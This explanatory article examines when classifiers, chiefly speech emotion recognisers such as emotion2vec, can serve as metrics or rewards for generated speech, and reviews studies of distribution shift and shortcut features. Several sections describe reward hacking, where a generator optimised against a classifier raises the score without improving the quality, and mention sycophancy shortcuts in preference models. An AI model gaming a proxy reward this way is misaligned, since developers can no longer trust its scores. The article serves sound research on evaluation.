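# Classifiers as Rewards and Metrics for Generated Outputs: When Their Judgements Transfer and When They Reward Shortcuts

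## What does it mean to let a classifier judge generated outputs?

A classifier is a model that assigns a label or a score to an input, such as whether a review is negative, a photograph shows a cat or a voice sounds sad. Engineers mostly train classifiers on natural data, meaning things that people wrote, photographed or said. They often then use the same classifiers to score the output of a generator, which is a model that produces speech, images, text or designs for molecules. The scores may be reported in a results table or used to guide the generator's training. Classifiers are attractive for this because they take less time and effort than human judges. A listening test needs recruits, headphones and hours of attention, whereas a classifier scores a clip in a fraction of a second.

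A developer asks a text-to-speech (TTS) system, which generates spoken audio from text, to read "You told me it was finished" in an angry voice. The developer then passes the clip to a speech emotion recognition (SER) model, which classifies the emotion expressed in a recording. The model gives anger a score of 90%, and the developer would like to conclude that a listener would hear anger.

That conclusion requires more than an accurate classifier. The acoustic patterns behind the 90% score must accompany audible anger both in human recordings and in this system's clips, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. The process that generated the clip must not have raised the score in some other way. The labels must also fit the clip. An SER model usually spreads its probability over a fixed list of emotions, so a clip that sounds like none of them, or like a damaged loudspeaker, still gets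 percentages that add up to 100.

In this example, audible anger is the target property, the quality people want the output to have. The 90% is a proxy score, a classifier's output used as a stand-in for the target property. The score becomes a reward when someone trains the generator, or selects among its outputs, to raise it. These terms also apply to preference models and learned quality predictors, such as models that estimate a clip's mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating listeners give it, usually from 1 to 5. A held-out judge is a human panel or a separately built model that scores the outputs and played no part in training the generator.

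*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as Δ = r* − r̃, where r* is the true value of an output and r̃ is its proxy score. A gap is not always harmful. If a classifier rates every clip ten points too high, it still ranks the clips correctly, which is all a developer needs to choose the better of two. Wang and colleagues therefore call a reward misspecified only when the proxy ranks outputs differently from the true objective. A correct ranking is not enough to support a claim such as "90% of our clips sound angry", because the number itself has to be right.

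### How hard different uses press on the score

Reporting is the use that puts the least pressure on a system to score well. The developer scores finished clips and reports the average without changing them. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a large TTS system from Alibaba, uses a public emotion classifier this way to compare the system with others. Reporting still creates some pressure over time, because a team that keeps whichever version scores higher is selecting on the score by hand.

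A classifier can also filter training data, passing or rejecting candidate examples before the generator learns from them. For CosyVoice 3, Du and colleagues ran several speech recognisers over audio from the internet and kept transcriptions where the recognisers differed on average by less than 15% of words. This kind of filter acts once, at a fixed threshold, and does not influence what the generator does with the remaining data.

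In best-of-n selection, the generator produces n candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This changes which clips reach the user without changing the generator. Suppose one clip in a hundred contains a buzz that the classifier scores as extreme anger. A user who receives a single random clip hears the buzz 1% of the time. If the developer instead draws a hundred clips and keeps the top scorer, the chance that at least one of them buzzes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Whenever that happens, a buzzing clip has the top score, so the user now hears the buzz about 63% of the time.

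Reinforcement learning uses the classifier's scores to train the generator, not just to select among its outputs. The generator produces clips, the classifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make clips like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of rounds, the generator may produce high-scoring clips on the first attempt, including kinds it almost never produced at the start.

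The most direct use passes the classifier's gradient back to the generator. The developer connects the two models and computes which small changes to the output would raise the score. Reinforcement learning can exploit a flaw in the classifier only after a sampled clip happens to trigger it, but a gradient can point towards the flaw before then.

This ordering is a rough guide. A long run of reinforcement learning can change a generator more than a few gradient steps can. To keep the trained generator close to the original, developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence between them, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

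### Three populations of outputs

A classifier's published accuracy is nearly always measured on natural data, such as recordings held out from its training corpus. Scoring a generator requires the classifier to be accurate on a different population, the generator's ordinary outputs, and using the score as a reward requires accuracy on a third, the outputs the generator produces after being optimised against that score.

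Accuracy on natural data gives no information by itself about the other two. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, describes an extreme case in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats are now dogs. A formerly perfect classifier would get every picture wrong, and nobody could detect the change from the unlabelled pictures alone. No one expects a TTS system's joyful voice to have the acoustics of human anger, but that expectation rests on knowledge about the TTS system, which an accuracy figure from human recordings does not contain. Milder failures do occur. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.64% accuracy on one set of human recordings and 15.31% on its synthetic counterpart.

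A classifier's good result on ordinary outputs does not show that it will judge optimised ones well. In the textbook's example, a lender notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in trainers, and starts to lend on that basis. The pattern was real at first, but soon every applicant wears Oxfords, with no change in creditworthiness. Optimising a generator has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation against a proxy pushes outputs into regions that were thinly represented in the evaluator's training data, where features that merely tend to accompany quality can dominate the score. The outputs also keep changing during training, so a listening test after the first thousand steps may not apply to the generator after fifty thousand.

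Whether an output counts as optimised or ordinary depends on which classifier scores it. If a generator is trained only to produce speech that is easy to transcribe, its clips are optimised output for the speech recogniser used in training. For an emotion classifier that was not used in training, the same clips are close to ordinary output, unless the two models respond to the same acoustic cues.

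### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is later used on. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that the terminology was inconsistent and proposed definitions that are still useful. A shift occurs whenever the joint distribution P(x, y) differs between training and use, where x is the input (a clip) and y is the label (its emotion). The named kinds of shift differ in which part of this distribution stays fixed.

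Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of correct labels for a given input, P(y | x), does not. For example, an SER model trained on studio recordings might be applied to synthetic clips with no breath noise and unusually even pitch. A listener would label any given sound as before, but the model now receives sounds that were rare or absent in training.

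Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in how common each label is, P(y), while the way each emotion sounds, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, an SER model might correctly flag 90% of angry clips and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. In a corpus where half the clips are angry, 90% of the flagged clips are truly angry. If the same model screens a customer-service voice that sounds angry in only 5% of its clips, that figure drops to about 32%, even though the model's error rates on angry and other clips are unchanged.

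Concept shift is a change in what the label means for the same input, so that P(y | x) differs while P(x) stays the same. For example, emotion corpora often label a clip with the emotion the actor was told to play, but the developer of a TTS system usually cares about the emotion listeners hear. A model that has learned the first label will be wrong about the second whenever the two differ.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. The textbook's correction for covariate shift gives extra weight to training examples that resemble the new data, and it works only if everything in the new data had some chance of appearing in training. It can't correct for a vocal artefact that no human voice produces, because human recordings contain no similar examples to reweight. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also list cases where the inputs and the labelling rule change together, which they set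 aside because they considered them impossible to solve. Generated speech may well be one of these cases, because the sounds are new and the link between a given cue and audible emotion may be new as well.

Three more terms describe problems in the classifier or caused by it. A shortcut feature, in the sense of *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is a cue that helps on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. If all the angry clips in a corpus came from one microphone, its hiss would be such a cue. A non-robust feature is a predictive pattern that a small change to the input can reverse. For labels y = ±1, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a feature f(x) for which the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive on ordinary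 data but falls below zero when an adversary can add to each input the worst change δ from a permitted set. The permitted changes are often too small for people to notice. A non-robust feature can still work well on new natural data, while a shortcut feature may fail when the source of the data changes. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the generator raises the reward in ways that fail to improve the target property or that damage it.

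### From evaluation to reward

In *Emotion Identification for Evaluation of Synthesized Emotional Speech* (2012), Steidl, Polzehl and colleagues proposed replacing listening tests with an emotion classifier. They explicitly assumed that a synthesis system is good if a classifier trained on human voices can recover the intended emotion, and they also checked this against people's judgements. They used a German corpus in which ten actors spoke neutral sentences in seven emotions. Their classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing boundaries between classes, and it used 1,582 acoustic measurements per clip. They always tested it on speakers who were not in its training data.

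The team then prepared five artificial versions of the corpus. Two were fully synthesized, with pitch, spectrum and timing all predicted from text, one with a flag specifying which emotion to produce and one without. Another two, again with and without the flag, used the timing of the human recording and predicted the rest. The team made the fifth by taking the human recording apart and reassembling it. Fifteen native German listeners then chose among the seven emotions for 35 clips of each version and of the originals. Guessing would score 14.3%.

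| Version | Listeners, 35 clips | Classifier, same 35 clips | Classifier, all 466 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full synthesis, no emotion flag | 15.6% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Full synthesis, emotion flag | 17.5% | 17.1% | 29.0% |
| Human timing, no emotion flag | 61.5% | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Human timing, emotion flag | 61.0% | 74.2% | 71.5% |
| Reassembled human recording | 79.8% | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| Original recording | 87.7% | 82.8% | 83.7% |

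Steidl and colleagues emphasised the agreement between the classifier and listeners, which is good on the large differences. Human timing scored far above predicted timing with both. They disagreed on whether the emotion flag helps. With human timing, the flag raised the classifier's score on the shared clips by more than eleven points but did not raise the listeners' score. That is a difference of only four clips out of 35, but the rise also appears across the full set. The classifier's jump from 14.1% to 29.0% under full synthesis is weaker evidence of a disagreement, because listeners never heard most of those clips, and neither score changed much on the ones they did hear. The flag may plausibly have taught the synthesiser the average acoustics of each emotion in the corpus, which the classifier had learned from the same corpus, without making the emotion more audible. Steidl and colleagues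 recommended the method for checking improvements during development, but were less sure of it for final judgements.

Nine years later, *Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Improved Emotion Discriminability* (Liu, Sisman and Li, 2021) used a classifier to train the generator. Liu and colleagues believed this was the first study of reinforcement learning in emotional speech synthesis. Their speech emotion recognition model scored 90.4% on human test recordings. The reward was the share of sampled clips for which the model gave the intended emotion a probability above 0.5, so a clip at 0.51 counted as much as one at 0.99. They warned that the generator "may find an unexpected way to achieve a high reward" and lose naturalness, so they alternated reward updates with ordinary training on recordings. Fifteen listeners preferred the system's emotional expression to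 that of two earlier systems, which is evidence that the target property rose along with the score in this case.

Later methods optimised more strongly for the classifier's score. *HPRO* (Nie, Xing and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from Liu and colleagues' work to training on pairs of better and worse clips, and then to rewards whose gradient passes directly into the generator. It reports that such optimisation tends to raise emotion scores but make speech much less intelligible. CosyVoice 3 uses the gradient approach. Du and colleagues trained it with rewards for correct transcription, and extended the method to other rewards, including emotion recognition and predicted MOS. When the goal was anger and the words gave no hint of it, adding the emotion reward raised the share of clips that a separate emotion classifier labelled angry from 48% to 68%. Du and colleagues add that the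 gain in emotion can harm pronunciation. Their published listening test does not list the version with the emotion reward separately, so it does not show whether people hear the extra anger.

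## Can a recogniser trained on human emotion judge synthetic speech?

In a paper presented at the 2026 ACL conference on computational linguistics, Ge and colleagues tested whether emotion recognisers are as accurate on synthetic voices as on human ones. The recogniser they studied most closely lost 22 percentage points of accuracy on one dataset and 84 on another when synthetic clips replaced human recordings. This is a strong reason to check that recogniser's scores on synthetic speech before trusting them. They also claim that current emotion recognisers in general fail on synthetic speech, but the evidence for this is weaker, because two other recognisers in the same paper lost little accuracy or gained some.

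### The recogniser, the recordings and the synthetic clips

The recogniser is emotion2vec, a widely used open model. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built it by taking data2vec, a general-purpose speech model, and training it further, without emotion labels, on 262 hours of English emotional speech from actors, television, YouTube and podcasts. This training uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher processes the whole clip. The student receives the same clip with short stretches hidden, and learns to reproduce the teacher's internal output, both for the hidden stretches and on average over the clip. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

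After this first stage of training, the network can turn any clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the sound. A small classifier then learns from labelled recordings which embeddings correspond to which emotion, while the large network's weights stay fixed. All the emotional speech in the first stage came from people, so the network had no chance to learn how synthetic voices sound.

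Ge and colleagues worked mainly with four collections of acted speech. In the Toronto emotional speech set (TESS), two actresses speak the phrase "Say the word" followed by one of 200 words, in seven emotions. In CREMA-D, 91 actors speak 12 emotionally neutral sentences, and in RAVDESS, 24 actors speak a few fixed sentences. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations among ten speakers, so the words often hint at the emotion.

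For synthetic speech, the team chose the open systems that they thought expressed emotions most strongly. CosyVoice 2 and IndexTTS 2 are text-to-speech systems, which can take the desired emotion from a reference recording or an instruction. Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice are speech-to-speech language models, which hold a spoken conversation. The first replies from these two models were too flat, so the team asked them to repeat the answer in, for example, a clearly angry tone, and used the second or third attempt.

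### Four explanations for the errors

In the first experiment, the two TTS systems read 3,028 sentences that GPT-4o had written, each with a target emotion. emotion2vec's labels matched the targets poorly. Ge and colleagues then considered four possible reasons.

Weak expression of emotions such as anger and sadness explains only part of the recogniser's low accuracy on synthetic speech. Four graduate students from the team's own research group, who knew each clip's target emotion, listened and answered yes or no to whether the clip expressed it clearly. Removing the clips that failed did not restore the recogniser's accuracy, and emotion2vec was not reliably more accurate on the synthesisers whose clips passed more often. In a later experiment, however, the same kind of filtering raised accuracy from about 35% to about 50%.

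Another possible explanation was a shortage of training examples. Earlier work had found emotion2vec weak on disgust, fear and surprise, which are rare in its labelled data. The errors on CosyVoice 2 partly fit this pattern. But on IndexTTS 2 and the two conversational models, accuracy also fell for happy, angry and sad clips, even though the recogniser was trained on many examples of these emotions.

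The sentences might also have been unfamiliar to emotion2vec, since GPT-4o's writing differs from an acting script. To test this, the team transcribed the TESS recordings with a speech recogniser and had all four systems speak the transcripts. Although the words were now the same as in the human recordings, emotion2vec still confused the emotions.

To examine the effect of synthesis itself, Ge and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of emotion2vec on human recordings from IEMOCAP, RAVDESS and TESS. They fine-tuned another on synthetic speech generated from the same transcripts, after removing clips with weak emotion, and tested both copies on both kinds of speech.

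| Copy of emotion2vec | IEMOCAP, human | IEMOCAP, synthetic | TESS, human | TESS, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human speech | 71.28% | 49.58% | 99.64% | 15.31% |
| Trained on synthetic speech | 55.67% | 89.20% | 15.00% | 91.84% |

Guessing among TESS's seven emotions would score about 14%, so each copy was almost useless on the kind of TESS speech it had not trained on, but the errors were not random. The human-trained copy got about half of the synthetic angry and fearful clips right, but none of the happy, neutral, sad or disgusted ones. The synthetic-trained copy got every neutral human recording right and almost none of the others, as would happen if it called nearly everything neutral.

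The gap on IEMOCAP is smaller and varies more between emotions. Accuracy on sad clips fell from 76% for human speech to 25% for synthetic speech, while accuracy on happy clips rose from 64% to 80%. The published percentages also imply that the test sets contain different mixtures of emotions, with neutral clips making up about half of the synthetic set but only a third of the human one. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because the average of the four per-emotion accuracies, which weights each emotion equally, still falls from 72% to 53%.

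Recognisers trained on synthetic speech also failed on human speech, but this may depend on the synthetic data. *SpeechSense* (2026) cites earlier work in which recognisers trained on high-quality synthetic speech performed competitively. Ge and colleagues had only about 4,000 labelled synthetic clips for training after filtering, so their result may not hold for larger and more varied collections.

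They also tried two commercial systems from OpenAI, again keeping only clips that the annotators had approved. With GPT-4o mini TTS, emotion2vec reached 46.42% on TESS sentences and 32.94% on CREMA-D sentences. With GPT-4o Audio, it reached 64.16% and 52.63%. The results depended heavily on the synthesiser, but even the best left more than a third of the labels wrong.

### Which stage of synthesis causes the errors?

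Recent text-to-speech systems typically build speech in three stages. First, a language model predicts a sequence of speech tokens from the text, each a code for a short slice of sound. Flow matching then turns the tokens into a mel-spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. This stage also uses a reference recording to set the voice. Finally, a vocoder converts the mel-spectrogram into an audio waveform.

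To separate the effects of these stages, Ge and colleagues extracted mel-spectrograms or tokens from TESS recordings and ran only the remaining steps of CosyVoice 2. In the rows below that start from tokens or text, the original recording also served as the voice reference.

| Starting point | Stages the system carried out | emotion2vec accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | None | 83.93% |
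| True mel-spectrogram | Vocoder | 82.43% |
| True tokens | Flow matching, vocoder | 84.07% |
| Text | Token prediction, flow matching, vocoder | 34.57% |
| Text, weak clips removed | Token prediction, flow matching, vocoder | About 50% |

The recordings score 83.93% here and 99.64% in the earlier table, presumably because this experiment used a version of emotion2vec without the fine-tuning on TESS. With predicted tokens, accuracy fell further as the voice reference became less like the target, going from half of the recording to the other TESS actress and then to a speaker from RAVDESS. IndexTTS 2 also lost most of its accuracy at the token stage.

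In this experiment with CosyVoice 2 on TESS, clips whose tokens came from a human performance were as easy to classify as the recordings, even after passing through the system's flow matching and vocoder. This makes it unlikely that a faint artificial quality in the system's audio causes the recogniser's errors.

The result is harder to interpret for the token stage. The tokens determine much of how a sentence is delivered, including its rhythm and emphasis, so replacing true tokens with predicted ones replaces an actress's performance with the system's own. Some of the fall in accuracy could have occurred because the system's performance was worse and the recogniser correctly did not classify it as, say, angry. Filtering out weak clips recovered about 15 of the 50 lost points. The other 35 are evidence of a fault in the recogniser only if ordinary listeners hear the target emotion in the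 clips that passed the filter.

### Hiding the synthesiser from the recogniser

Ge and colleagues suspected that traces of the synthesiser were obscuring emotion in the embeddings. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, some synthetic clips formed clusters away from the human recordings. Each cluster contained clips from one synthesiser, with every emotion represented.

They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from an embedding. The probes told human from synthetic speech with 99.81% accuracy, and identified the vocoder with 96.25% accuracy, the synthesis model with 75.01%, and the emotion with only 59.86%. These figures are not directly comparable, because choosing between human and synthetic is easier than choosing among several emotions.

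A more basic limitation is that a probe can detect information in an embedding even if an emotion classifier working from that embedding doesn't use it. For example, a probe could nearly always identify the vocoder, yet passing a recording through CosyVoice 2's vocoder lowered emotion2vec's accuracy by only 1.5 points. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *The False Resonance* that the similarity between two emotion2vec embeddings often depends more on the words and the speaker than on the emotion. They suggest that a trained classification layer filters out much of the information about words and speaker.

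A better test is to remove the traces and see whether accuracy improves. Ge and colleagues trained a classifier on a mixture of human and synthetic speech in the ordinary way, and then repeated this with domain-adversarial training. In this method, a small network transforms the embedding and passes the result to two classifiers. One predicts the emotion and the other predicts the clip's origin, for example whether it is human or synthetic. The small network learns to make the first task easy and the second one hard. In effect it minimises

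L_emotion − λ · L_origin,

where each L measures a classifier's error and λ sets how much weight to give to hiding the origin. During training, the method passes the origin classifier's gradient back with its sign reversed, so a change that would have helped that classifier becomes a change that hinders it. If this works fully, the emotion classifier cannot rely on the clip's origin, because its input no longer contains that information.

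The team tested the results on two sets of synthetic CREMA-D clips that were not used in training. In the first set, CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio, which had appeared in training with other texts, spoke sentences that had appeared there as human recordings. The second set came from four synthesisers that were not used in training: IndexTTS 2, GLM-4-Voice and the two OpenAI systems.

With ordinary training, the recogniser averaged 88.73% on familiar kinds of synthetic speech, but scored only 32.77% on the first new set and 49.38% on the second. The team then tried six versions of adversarial training, which differed in the aspects of the speech's origin they hid or in how they balanced the training batches. All six did better on the first set, scoring between 41.22% and 51.35%. On the second set, the best version gained less than one point, and the other five lost between two and six points.

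Ge and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not improve generalisation. This is fair for new synthesisers, but it understates the benefit on the first set, where the gain was up to 19 points. That gain is better evidence than the probes that the classifier had been using traces of the synthesiser, since hiding them improved its answers. The paper's broader explanation is that recognisers exploit "non-robust shortcuts". The experiments are consistent with this, but they do not identify which acoustic cue misleads the classifier on an unfamiliar synthesiser.

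Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a larger model that processes audio and text, did better after fine-tuning on the same mixture of training data. It reached 68.92% on the first new set and 57.07% on the second, still well below the 96% it achieved on familiar kinds of synthetic speech.

### Models that follow the words

A developer can give a speech language model a recording and ask it in writing which emotion the voice expresses. Ge and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio. The models averaged 73.3% on two datasets where the words tend to reveal the emotion, and 19.6% on TESS and CREMA-D, where the words do not. Telling the models to ignore the text completely made no difference.

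Those datasets differ in more than their wording, but *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima et al., 2025) varied the words and the tone separately. The researchers used three TTS systems to speak 104 sentences in four emotional tones each, so a cheerful sentence about adopting a puppy might come out angry. They told four speech language models to judge emotion only from the tone of voice. When a sentence named an emotion, the models chose that emotion for 80% to 100% of clips and the emotion in the voice for 25% to 29%. A model that ignored the voice would have matched it in 25% of clips, because words and tone agreed in one clip out of four.

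*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six audio models, which followed the words over the emotional tone in 69% to 99% of clips where the two conflicted. The effect was weaker for sarcasm and pacing, at 21% to 65%. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) finds that conflict between words and tone also raises errors on conversational and spontaneous speech, so synthetic or acted voices are not the only cause.

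Audio LLMs recognise emotion poorly when the words are neutral. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested five models on human recordings of sentences with emotionally neutral wording, some of them from TESS and CREMA-D. The models scored between 16.5% and 34.9%, while guessing would have scored 12.5%.

Words carry some information about how a speaker sounds, which helps explain why models that rely on them can pass ordinary tests. *The Correlation Between Emotion in Text and Speech Segments is Limited* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) compared emotion predicted from podcast transcripts with people's ratings of emotion in the speech. The highest correlations for language models were 0.63 for valence (how positive or negative the emotion is), 0.38 for arousal (how energetic the speaker is) and only 0.12 for dominance. A transcript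 may therefore show that a speaker is unhappy without showing whether they sound furious or resigned.

A judge that relies on the words is a particular problem when comparing TTS systems. The systems usually read the same sentences, so they will get similar scores however they deliver them. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which asks audio models to compare pairs of clips, also finds that the models rely too heavily on the text when judging speaking style. Training can reduce this reliance. Ge and colleagues report that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni led it to use acoustic cues instead of the text.

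### How far does the finding extend beyond emotion2vec?

Ge and colleagues also tested C2SER, an open emotion recogniser built around a language model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They write that both show a significant gap between human and synthetic speech, but their results do not support this. On IEMOCAP, C2SER scored 78.64% on human recordings and 74.24% on synthetic clips. On TESS, it scored 47.50% on human recordings and 54.59% on synthetic clips. Gemini did better on synthetic speech for both datasets, rising from 65.10% to 72.02% on IEMOCAP and from 22.14% to 26.53% on TESS.

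These results don't show that either model is a dependable judge. Gemini did little better than guessing on TESS, and the words may have helped both models on IEMOCAP. The comparison also favours synthetic speech, because the annotators removed unclear synthetic clips but did not filter the human recordings. A gap might well appear if both sets were treated the same way. Still, C2SER scored 39 points higher than the human-trained emotion2vec on synthetic TESS, despite scoring less than half as well on the human recordings. The near-total collapse on TESS was therefore specific to one recogniser, and accuracy on human speech did not predict which recogniser would avoid it.

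TESS probably exaggerates the drop in accuracy on synthetic speech. The fine-tuned emotion2vec was trained and tested on the same two actresses saying the same opening phrase, so it could reach 99.64% by learning how those two women perform each emotion. On RAVDESS, which has 24 actors, the same model scored 77.88%. Accuracy on TESS sentences might also have fallen steeply with an unfamiliar human voice, but the study didn't test this. The 22-point loss on IEMOCAP is probably a better guide to what a developer should expect, though IEMOCAP has only ten speakers.

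The annotators are the other weak point. Because they knew the intended emotion, they may have heard what they expected and passed clips that another listener would have labelled differently. In *EmoNet-Voice* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025), annotators with psychology degrees also knew the target emotion of each synthetic clip, yet their ratings agreed very little, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.14, where 1 is perfect consistency. However, they were judging 40 fine-grained emotions, including awe and concentration, which is much harder than judging seven basic ones.

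Listeners who are not told the intended emotion often fail to identify it. Corrêa and colleagues asked 40 people to identify the emotion in a sample of their clips. The listeners were right for 70.8% of human recordings, 62.0% of clips from F5-TTS, 58.1% from CosyVoice 2 and 39.4% from StyleTTS 2. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) had three evaluators label 150 clips that IndexTTS 2 had modelled on CREMA-D recordings. Their majority vote matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time, and their mistakes resembled those that people make on the original recordings. A recogniser that agreed perfectly with listeners like these would score around 60% against the intended labels, so people may also make some of the errors that Ge and colleagues count against emotion2vec.

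Nobody appears to have directly repeated Ge and colleagues' experiments. The closest independent check comes from Corrêa and colleagues, who fine-tuned an acoustic recogniser, for which they cite emotion2vec, on human recordings. It scored between 47% and 53% on speech from CosyVoice 2, depending on the type of sentence. This was 5 to 11 points below their listeners, a much milder failure than the one on TESS.

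The same recogniser would still have been a poor guide to which TTS system to use, because its accuracy was roughly equal for all three. It stayed between 46% and 53%, while the listeners' accuracy ranged from 39% to 62%. The recogniser was more accurate than the listeners on StyleTTS 2, the system whose emotions people found hardest to identify.

*The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with listeners on a larger scale. Four to nine people rated each clip from 13 emotional TTS systems, and research teams competed to predict the ratings. In one part of the contest, teams predicted which emotions listeners would perceive, and all six entrants beat the baseline, an emotion2vec model with no extra training. In another part, teams predicted how well listeners would think a clip matched its intended emotion. The best entry, trained on listeners'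 ratings of synthetic speech, reached a rank correlation of 0.785 with the actual ratings on a test set that included some systems absent from the training data.

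## Why can an accurate classifier rely on the wrong cues?

Training adjusts a classifier until it makes few errors on labelled examples. Any cue that predicts the labels helps reduce those errors, even if it is unrelated to the target property. If the angry recordings in a corpus have strained voices and also come from a studio with a faint electrical hum, a classifier can learn the strain, the hum or both. Its accuracy on other recordings from the same corpus won't show which it learned. The difference appears when a generator produces one cue without the other.

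### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a classifier has to decide which clips are angry, and half of them are. A strained voice is the core cue, and it gives the right answer for 80% of both human and generated clips. A hum in the audio is the shortcut. It gives the right answer for 95% of human recordings but only 50% of generated clips, because there it occurs at random.

A model that follows the hum scores 95% on human recordings and 50% on generated clips. A model that follows the voice scores 80% on both. A developer who tests only on human recordings will choose the model that follows the hum.

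A classifier that uses both cues has the same problem. If the cues' errors are independent, the best combination weights each cue by its log-odds of being right, which is ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.4 for the voice and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 for the hum. The hum outweighs the voice whenever they conflict, so the classifier gives the same labels as it would from the hum alone. The voice changes only its confidence, which is about 99% when the cues agree and 83% when they conflict. On generated clips the cues agree half the time, so the classifier's average confidence is about 91% even though half its labels are wrong.

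Suppose a developer trains the generator to raise the anger score, and the generator learns to add the hum to every clip without changing the voices.

| Clips | Accuracy, following the hum | Accuracy, following the voice | Share called angry, following the hum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Ordinary generated clips | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Generated clips after optimisation | 50% | 80% | 100% |

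Optimisation leaves the hum model's accuracy at 50%, but the proxy score doubles without any clip sounding angrier.

### Why training can stop at the shortcut

Training changes a classifier most where its predictions are poor. Under the usual loss for two classes, the size of the error signal from each example is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When the hum raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, the signal falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the example then does little to make the model learn about the voice. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes this effect and adds that the model tends to overfit the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a simple mathematical task, in which the spurious feature competes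 with the intended one during training and eventually suppresses it.

If this explanation is right, changing the training objective should change which cues a classifier relies on. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. Li and colleagues compared this with generative classifiers, which learn p(x | y), the probability of the whole input given each label, and then use Bayes' rule to choose a label. To do well on its objective, a generative classifier has to model the rest of the clip as well as the hum.

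One test used bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. On the group of photographs where each model was least accurate, accuracy rose from 32.2% with ordinary training to 79.4% with a generative classifier. The generative approach also did best under distribution shift on the other four benchmarks, though on one of them, a collection of online comments, ordinary test accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The two kinds of classifier used different network designs, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

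Earlier training also affects which cues a classifier relies on. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained the same network to tell dogs from cats on data that contained a shortcut. The network relied mainly on the shortcut when trained from scratch, but relied more on the animals when it had first been trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes dogs and cats.

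### Cues that fail when the source changes

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Shape, position and pixel count all fit the training pictures equally well, although people expect the rule to be about shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would not have taken this particular shortcut, because its design makes it treat a shape similarly wherever it appears.

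A pneumonia detector worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that many emotion recognition studies allow a similar shortcut by putting the same actors in the training and test sets. Each actor in the corpora it discusses performs every emotion, so recognising the actor isn't enough to identify the emotion. The model must also learn how that actor performs anger or sadness, which helps with more clips of the same actor but may not help with a stranger. For text preference models, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists shortcuts such as long answers, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, all of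 which can accompany the answers people prefer in the training data.

### Cues that predict well but are fragile

The hum in the worked example is a quirk of one corpus. Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers also use patterns that help classify new natural data but mean nothing to people. They took a standard classifier and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random, added a tiny change that made the classifier choose that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

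The new classifier scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Since the labels had almost no connection to what people could see in the training pictures, the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs. In a harder version, each class received one fixed replacement label, so every dog might be labelled a cat. A classifier that relied on visible features would get ordinary photographs systematically wrong, but the one trained on these labels still got 43.7% right.

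Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two qualifications. Gabriel Goh found that the tiny changes also contain a little visible information about the new class, which could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. This explanation applies less to the fixed version, where the visible features point to the wrong label. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use these predictive patterns, so non-robust features are not the only reason small changes can fool a classifier.

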